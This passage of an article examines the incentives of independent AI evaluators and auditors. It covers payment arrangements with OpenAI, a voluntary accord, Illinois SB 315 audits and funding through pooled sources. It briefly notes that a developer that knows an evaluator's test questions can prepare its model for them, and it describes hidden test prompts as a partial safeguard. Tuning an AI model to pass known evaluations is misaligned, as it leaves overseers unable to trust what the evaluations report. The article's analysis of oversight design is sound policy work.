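It is unclear who pays for all of this. METR's policy rules out taking OpenAI's money. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI's general terms provide for payment in money or computing power, regardless of the findings. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may still prefer to avoid a false alarm. Apollo's four-month period and Transluce's six-week period were still running at the start of December, so it was too early to judge their reports.

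### The accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. The accord does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or how they would report. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. A company could do nothing without breaking the law, or hire a lenient evaluator and say it had kept its promise. Evaluators who want the work therefore have more reason to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real dangers, at least until a disaster happens.

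From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will hire the auditors, and presumably pay them, so an auditor deciding whether to report a breach will know that the client could hire someone else next time. After a disaster, though, investigators would be more likely to ask why the auditor had missed something. Even if an audit finds that a company followed every rule, it may not show whether the rules were good enough.

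A company that knows an evaluator's questions can prepare its model for them. One partial solution is to hide the questions from the company. MINT Research describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in 2026, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

Changing who pays the evaluators would do more to reduce the influence of blame. Anthropic says that in the long term their funding should come from pooled or government sources. If every large developer paid into one fund and a public body assigned the evaluators, a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by hiring a more lenient evaluator. Evaluators would then have less to fear from raising a false alarm but no less from missing a danger, so the public body would need to track both kinds of error.
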